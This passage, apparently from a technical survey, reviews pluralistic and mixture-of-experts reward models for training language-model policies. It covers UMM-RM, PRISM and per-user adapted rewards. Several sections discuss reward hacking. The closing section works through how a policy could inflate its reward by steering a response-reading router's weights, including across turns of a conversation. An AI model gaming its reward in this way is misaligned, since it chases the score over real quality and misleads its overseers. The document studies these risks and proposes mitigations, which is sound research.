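A policy that adapts to its user can give the two groups different answers. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated control tasks. The method builds on DRMs but finds its directions in the differences between preferred and rejected recordings. A new user's answers to some comparison questions set the weights, and the resulting reward is used to train a policy for that user. Each direction appears with both signs, so the method can represent opposite tastes.

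Accuracy on preference pairs is not enough to train a successful policy. In their simplest robot-kitchen task, anonymous labels gave 90.4% accuracy but only 33% task success, compared with 83% success when the learner knew the annotators' identities.

Training a full language model for every user would be expensive. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping one shared policy and storing a small adapter for each user, or using the user's reward while generating text. The simplest option requires no policy training: the shared policy generates several responses and the user's reward model selects one. A user who matches the first expert gets A, and one who matches the second gets B. This works only if the shared policy still produces both A and B, and a policy trained on the lower-score rule might produce only C.

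### Whether mixtures resist exploitation

A policy can raise its reward by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of writing better responses. Researchers call this reward hacking, and several have proposed mixtures of experts as a defence. If the experts make different errors, a response that exploits one expert's errors may not score well with the others. But even a reward model that can't be exploited could score each response the same way for everyone, and so fail to represent people who disagree.

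In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) put the experts inside the network rather than using them as separate scoring functions. They copied the feed-forward layers of a language model, which process each token separately, into eight experts. One shared expert processed every token with a weight of 0.75, and a router chose two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preference pairs, they averaged the experts' parameters to make an ordinary model with a single score. They learned the averaging weights from 1,000 of the training pairs.

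They then trained policies for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. To detect reward hacking, they scored the responses with a larger reward model. When the policy was trained with an ordinary reward model on a 1.1-billion-parameter backbone, the larger model's scores rose early and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising. When the policy was trained with the merged experts, the larger model's scores also fell after their peak but stayed well above those for the policy trained with the ordinary model.

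GPT-4.1 nano compared the final policies' responses. The "mean ensemble" in the table averages the scores of four reward models trained with different random seeds.

| Merged model | Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two active experts | Ordinary reward model | 28.9% | 44.0% | 27.1% |
| Six active experts | Ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Four active experts | Mean ensemble | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
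| Six active experts | Mean ensemble | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |

The version with six active experts did best, but the one with four did worse than an ensemble that simply averaged separate models. The main advantage over the ensemble may therefore be speed. The merged model scored responses as fast as an ordinary reward model, while the ensemble took four times as long. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share some of their errors. The experiment tests only robustness, because the merged model gives one score per response and the data had no known groups.

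Zhou and colleagues tested PRISM, their reward model with a mean and a spread for each expert. They trained three policies with GRPO on about 10,000 open-ended tasks, each with a baseline response and scoring criteria. PRISM's reward was its predicted probability that the policy's response would beat the baseline. The language model DeepSeek-v3.2 expanded the scoring criteria and judged the trained policies' responses against the baselines.

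The policies' win rates peaked early and then fell sharply when the reward was a single Bradley-Terry score, but stayed higher and more stable with the full PRISM reward. The table gives the final policies' scores on Arena-Hard v2.0, a separate benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Reward used in training | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 1.2 | 2.55 | 12.7 |
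| Single score | 2.3 | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| PRISM with equal expert weights | 2.75 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| PRISM's weighted average of means | 3.05 | 6.15 | 19.2 |
| Full PRISM reward | 3.75 | 6.55 | 20.2 |

Every trained policy beat its untrained version, including those trained on the single score, so the collapse in the training curves doesn't mean that the single score ruined the policies in general. On Qwen3, the single score did about as well as PRISM's weighted average.

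Zhou and colleagues credit the gap between the last two rows to the spreads. But the full reward is also a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, while the weighted average has no fixed upper limit. Raising a response's score adds little reward once its probability of beating the baseline is close to 1. A useful control would apply the logistic function to the difference between the averaged scores of the response and the baseline. Limiting the reward isn't enough by itself to beat the weighted average, since the version with equal weights also uses probabilities and scored lower.

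The experiment supports the claim that PRISM gives a more robust training signal. It had no groups with opposite preferences about the same task, so it does not support the claim that the trained policies preserve disagreement between people.

### Training towards a stated criterion

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing conflicting preferences, since they trained separate policies for creativity and scientific rigour. They adapted their sparse mixture to each criterion, then used each adapted reward to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps of GRPO. For comparison, they trained a policy on the unadapted mixture. A language model compared the policies' responses to 200 test prompts.

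| Criterion | Which policy better met the criterion | Which policy had better overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Adapted 53.0%, unadapted 45.5% | Adapted 52.5%, unadapted 45.5% |
| Scientific rigour | Adapted 52.0%, unadapted 44.5% | Adapted 52.5%, unadapted 45.0% |

Each lead on the target criterion is 15 prompts, such as 106 wins to 91 for creativity. If the two policies were equally good, the difference in wins would have a standard error of about 14 prompts, so either lead could easily be due to chance. Both leads are in the expected direction, but even combined they are only about one and a half standard errors from zero.

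The policy's gains are also much smaller than the reward model's, whose accuracy on creativity pairs rose 31 points, from 29% to 60%, after adaptation. The untrained policy may already have followed the prompts well, or 1,000 steps may have been too few. The comparison covers only the target criterion and overall quality. It doesn't show whether the creative policy became less rigorous and the rigorous one less creative, so we can't tell whether training favored one conflicting criterion over the other. It also includes no individual users, so it doesn't show whether the method works when two people want different answers.

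### A router that the policy can influence

Policy training also affects which inputs the router should take. If the router takes the response as well as the prompt, the policy can raise an averaged reward by changing the experts' weights, whereas with the prompt alone it can do so only by raising their scores.

Suppose a response scores 2 for accuracy and 8 for humour, and the router gives these experts weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The reward is 2.6. The policy then adds a phrase that makes the response look like comedy, and the weights move to 0.5 and 0.5. The reward rises to 5.0 even if neither expert's score has changed. For a small change in the response, the change in reward is approximately

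Σₖ gₖ Δrₖ + Σₖ rₖ Δgₖ

The second sum is zero if the router reads only the prompt. If the router reads the response, the sum depends on the levels of the experts' scores as well as their margins, so the arbitrary constants matter again, even for an average. If the humour expert's scores were all 10 points higher, the same phrase would raise the reward by 6.4 instead of 2.4.

Fu and Xue have a similar concern about the router inside their network, which reads the response's tokens. If the router keeps choosing an expert with a strange bias, the policy can learn to exploit that expert. Merging the experts removes the router, so comparing the merged and unmerged versions gives some evidence about this risk. With four active experts, the merged version reached higher scores from the larger reward model sooner and then stayed fairly stable. With six, it reached a higher peak but then declined,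 while the unmerged version generally kept improving. A router that reads the response therefore doesn't always make exploitation worse, but merging also changes the experts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the router's effect.

Reading the response does help BayesianRouter judge which reward model to trust. A developer could keep part of this benefit by computing the weights from the prompt and a few responses from the starting model, then holding those weights fixed while the policy trains. Logging the weights and the separate scores during training would also show whether a policy's reward is rising mainly because the weights have moved.

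The policy cannot influence a prompt-only router's weights when a conversation has only one reply. In a longer conversation, the prompt can include the whole dialogue so far, as Halpern and colleagues note in their definition, and the policy wrote some of that text. If training rewards whole conversations, the policy could learn to joke in its first reply so that the router gives humour more weight in the next. Computing the weights from only the user's messages and stated criteria would remove this direct influence, though the policy could still affect what the user writes next.
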